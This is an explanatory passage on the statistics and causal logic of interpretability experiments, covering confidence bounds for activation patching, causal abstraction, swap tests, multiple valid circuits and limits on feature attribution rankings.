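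If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality says that the average score lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true mean with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.030. This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking and stops at a convenient moment.

Asiaee divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points, giving the nth point a share proportional to 1/n². This increases the margin at 2,000 tests to 0.070, but keeps it valid even if the researcher checks the results after every test.

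A method based on betting gives much smaller margins. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the true mean is some number m. If the claim is correct and the bets are fair, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The method therefore rules out every m against which the gambler has reached $20. When scores vary little, the gambler wins quickly against wrong values. On GPT-2 Small, the margin was about 0.005 after 2,000 tests.

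Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. They then weight each result by the intervention's planned frequency divided by its actual frequency, so a result counts half as much if its intervention was sampled twice as often as planned. A fixed share of the tests still follows the original plan, which keeps any weight from becoming too large. In one experiment on a nearly accurate simplified network, concentrating on likely failures doubled the number of tests needed to certify the network, so this approach is more useful for finding failures than for confirming success.

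Selecting the best of a network's many parts requires a further correction. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so if each has its own 95% confidence interval, about seven intervals will miss the true value on average. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% error rate by 144.

Asiaee applied the method to circuits for the "Mary and John" task. A circuit of 13 heads restored an average of 97.2% of the model's normal behaviour. Using the betting method, Asiaee certified after 102 tests that the true average was at least 90%. The simpler method needed 1,875 tests. A circuit of only three heads restored 96.4%. These guarantees cover only sampling error. If a patch works through a pathway that the model never normally uses, more tests will make the estimate more precise, but it will still measure the wrong mechanism.

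The choice of interventions can also change a result by far more than its margin of error. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits, keeping those whose activations varied most. He then made the same swaps of activations between images in the original and reduced networks. The two networks gave the same answer 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

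## From a measured effect to an explanation

An experiment on activations can show precisely how far a given change moves the output on a given set of prompts. Researchers usually want to conclude more, such as what the model computes or how it will behave on new prompts, and those conclusions need further evidence.

### Three levels of claim

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's hierarchy to separate claims about associations, interventions and counterfactuals. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests unless someone gets round the refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt designed for that purpose.

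| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do a layer's activations predict refusal? | One can read refusal off this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them here changes refusals under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
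| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse a prompt that it actually answered? | The change would have worked on this run | The change would work on other prompts |

Suppose that adding a vector to one layer raises the refusal rate on 500 harmful prompts from 20% to 90%. The vector might help the model recognise harm, make every request look harmful, or only make words such as "sorry" more likely. All three explanations would fit this result, but they predict different behaviour on a harmless question about cooking, or on a jailbreak that forbids the model to apologise.

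The experiment also shows only that the change is sufficient to cause refusals, not that the model normally refuses in this way. To test whether an activation is necessary, an experimenter has to remove it from runs in which the model would otherwise refuse. Even then, backup components can compensate for the removal and hide the activation's usual effect.

Counterfactual claims rank highest in the hierarchy, but they are not the most general, because a change that works on one run may fail on the next prompt. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier findings that some edits to a model's knowledge stopped working when the question was reworded, and that steering vectors became unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

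They also checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They judged the wording partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely, so the figure measures how often claims are ambiguous, not how often they are wrong.

### Testing a whole mechanism

One way to explain an effect is to propose a mechanism and then test what it predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores their sum in a particular place, and then adds the third.

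To test this, an experimenter runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then patches the activation at that place from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the place stored only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the network didn't use the place, the output would stay at 6. The swap tests what information the activation carries, whereas an attribution gives only a single number for how much the activation contributes.

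Researchers score a hypothesis by the share of swaps that give the predicted output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, show that a network can give every correct answer and still fail some swaps. Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two internal units:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂.

The network outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise.

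| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 1 |

The network's outputs match a logical "and". The hypothesis is that h₁ carries x₁, h₂ carries x₂, and the last step outputs 1 only if both are 1. We can test this by replacing h₁ in the run on (0, 1) with its value from the run on (1, 0). The hypothesis predicts an output of 1, because both units now carry a 1. But the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs 0.

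Swapping each of two units across 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 swaps. Of these, 26 give the predicted output, for a score of 81.25%. This score is misleadingly high, because the hypothesis predicts an output of 0 for 24 of the swaps, so a network that always output 0 would score 75%. Only two of the eight swaps that should give 1 do so, and both copy an activation from a run on the same input, which changes nothing.

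The failures show that the hypothesis left out part of how the network works. Each unit also receives a little of the other input. The network needs this to recognise (1, 1), because the weights of 0.45 and 0.5 are not enough to push the sum past 1. After a single training step on one of the failed swaps, the network passed all 32.

A hypothesis can also fail because the experimenter swaps the wrong things. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which each of a network's two units holds a mixture of both inputs. If we plot the two activations as a point, the mixing is a rotation by 20 degrees. The hypothesis fails the test when the experimenter swaps single units, but passes completely when the experimenter undoes the rotation before swapping the coordinates. The paper introduces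 distributed alignment search, which uses training to find a suitable rotation.

A perfect score can leave unclear what a network has computed. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. The hypothesis that the model stores whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal", scored 100%. But the stored information turned out to be separate representations of the two words. These were enough to compute the relation, though the model had not yet computed it at that point.

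### Many mechanisms can pass the same test

More than one mechanism may pass the same test. For example, a program could compute the exclusive-or of A and B as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both versions give the same outputs, but only the first has a step that checks whether both inputs are 1.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on the exclusive-or, and searched for every explanation that met the field's usual standards. They did this in two ways:

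- **Circuit first.** They looked for parts of the network that could compute the exclusive-or alone, then for ways to interpret each unit as a logical operation. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that passed every swap test. They found 159 perfect matches, and both algorithms had some.

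Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first search. Networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and two circuits may differ by only one connection. But both algorithms passed, so the way explanations are counted doesn't account for all of the disagreement. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

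An exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, but researchers can search a small group of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as one where a model must identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before answering "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a question about the first step alone. In three small language models, this made the model prefer the first step's answer, here "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

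Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer, so it would be wrong to call either one "the" mechanism. The groups still worked when Yavuz reworded the original question, but they had much weaker effects on other questions.

In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. This comparison couldn't show whether the 12 neurons held information about the city. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other cities had almost no effect, and their activations were nearly the same on every question, so the model seemed to depend on them as a constant background signal.

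### When the mapping does the work

A swap test needs a mapping that says which activations correspond to each step of the hypothesised algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- one could list all the possible inputs;
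- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- some setting of each layer can produce any given output;
- the order of the algorithm's steps can match the order of the layers;
- the network solves the task.

If different inputs always produce different activations, the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can therefore compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and then put the network into a state that produces this output. The network then passes the test even though the mapping performed the algorithm's computation.

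Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice. They trained complicated mappings on language models with random weights, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. These models could not do the task, but they scored 100% on swap tests of an algorithm for it. The scores were low when the test sentences contained names the mappings had not seen in training. Testing a mapping on new kinds of input is therefore a useful safeguard.

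Limiting mappings to linear ones, such as rotations, rules out this proof but only partly solves the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose the model also stores the subject's gender in a neuron that no later computation uses. A linear mapping can combine gender with number and make gender appear to control the verb.

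For example, suppose the gender neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and another neuron is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The verb depends only on the second neuron. A mapping could treat the sum of the two neurons as a single feature and set it by changing both equally. The sum is −3 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Copying the feature from "woman" to "man" therefore adds 2 to each neuron, so the second goes from −1 to 1 and the model outputs "The man are".

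This false feature is easy to expose because changing "man" to "woman" in the prompt does not change the verb. A false intermediate step in a calculation would be harder to detect if the hypothesis also predicted the right outputs. Sutter and colleagues found false features in real models, on verb agreement and two-digit addition, using mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing swap tests is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful.

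### Correlated features and retrained models

The rival explanations so far have all been of one network, but an explanation that is correct for one network may be wrong for the next one after retraining. Two rain sensors, X and W, that nearly always agree are about equally useful for prediction, so one training run might produce a network that relies mostly on X and another might produce one that relies mostly on W.

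Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can then have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

The theorem assumes what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property: for any two features in a correlated group, each gets more credit than the other in some trained model. A complete ranking must place one of the two sensors above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both programs. Because the two programs credit the sensors in opposite orders, a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of them.

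Caraker and colleagues argue that the assumption holds if the two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure has no built-in bias toward either one. Each order is then equally likely, so two independently trained models disagree about the order half the time. They argue only informally that exact ties almost never occur, which is a step in this argument.

Real features are rarely interchangeable, and their ranking is stable when their effects on the outcome differ enough, but it is unclear how large the difference must be. For two features with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, the ranking reversed 48% of the time in one of the paper's experiments and never in another. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets the researchers surveyed, so the problem seems to be common.

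Their remedy is to average the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and report ties between features that the average cannot separate. This is sensible for describing which features models trained on certain data tend to use. They also recommend it for telling people why a lender refused them credit, which seems mistaken. A single model made that decision, and the average would include at least 24 others that had no part in it. The theorem does not rule out a faithful and complete ranking for the model that made the decision.

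Caraker and colleagues also calculate how many experiments it takes to find out which of two correlated features has the larger effect on an outcome. Suppose that the effects are β + δ and β − δ, and that the experimenter sets one feature to 1 and measures the outcome, which has noise of variance σ². The number of samples needed is at least

n = (z_α + z_η)² σ² / [4δ² (1 − ρ′)²],

where z_α and z_η depend on the two permitted error rates and ρ′ is the correlation that remains between the features after the intervention. With error rates of 5%, σ = 1 and δ = 0.1, this is 271 samples if the intervention removes the correlation and about 27,000 if a correlation of 0.9 remains.

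The features remain correlated under intervention only if changing one also changes the other, as often happens when editing concepts in a text. When an experimenter overwrites one input of a network, ρ′ is 0, so the bound no longer depends on how correlated the features usually are.

It also applies only when the analyst looks at the average outcome and ignores the other feature's value in each sample. An analyst who recorded that value could use whatever independent variation it still had. About 1,350 samples would then be enough in the example with a remaining correlation of 0.9.

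### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Joshi and colleagues don't expect evidence to single out one explanation. They recommend stating the set of explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish, called an equivalence class, and claiming only what those explanations share. For the exclusive-or network, a researcher could report what the network outputs, but not whether any unit detects that both inputs are 1.

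New kinds of experiment can make the class smaller. Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet to distinguish two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same. How small the class has to be depends on the purpose. Steering a model towards a concept may require knowing only which group of dimensions represents it, while editing one piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual dimensions.

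Researchers disagree about whether the different circuits found in language models are equivalent in this sense. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, varying the inputs for the same task produced different circuits with the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its own circuits were interchangeable and found that they were not. Both papers may be right about the circuits they studied. Which circuit a search finds matters little if the circuits are interchangeable, but otherwise a claim about "the circuit" can depend on choices that another careful analyst would have made differently.

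Another reply is to limit the mappings. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) shows that some limit is necessary, because without one, any two circuits with spare parts would count as having the same interpretation.

Researchers usually allow only linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports this choice on the grounds that later parts of a system can probably make easy use of information that a linear mapping can extract. Sutter and colleagues' experiments on sentence completion offer some support, since linear mappings scored well only once a model had learned the task, while the most complicated mappings scored well throughout training. However, small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols have stored them in a clearly nonlinear form, which a linear search could miss. The choice of mapping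 is therefore an assumption about how the network stores information, and a swap test alone cannot justify it.

Some researchers think that a useful explanation doesn't have to be unique. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Neel Nanda and colleagues, who would judge interpretability by its results on well-chosen practical tasks. Méloux and colleagues also take the view seriously, and point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

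The comparison with physics works only if the rival explanations give the same predictions about everything that matters. Two explanations of refusal may give the same predictions for 500 test prompts but different ones for the next jailbreak. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practical task supports a wider claim only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task and fail elsewhere. This seems right for safety claims about untested prompts. But a developer who only wants more refusals on requests like the tested ones can rely on the measured effect, as long as new samples of those requests confirm it and harmless requests still get answers.
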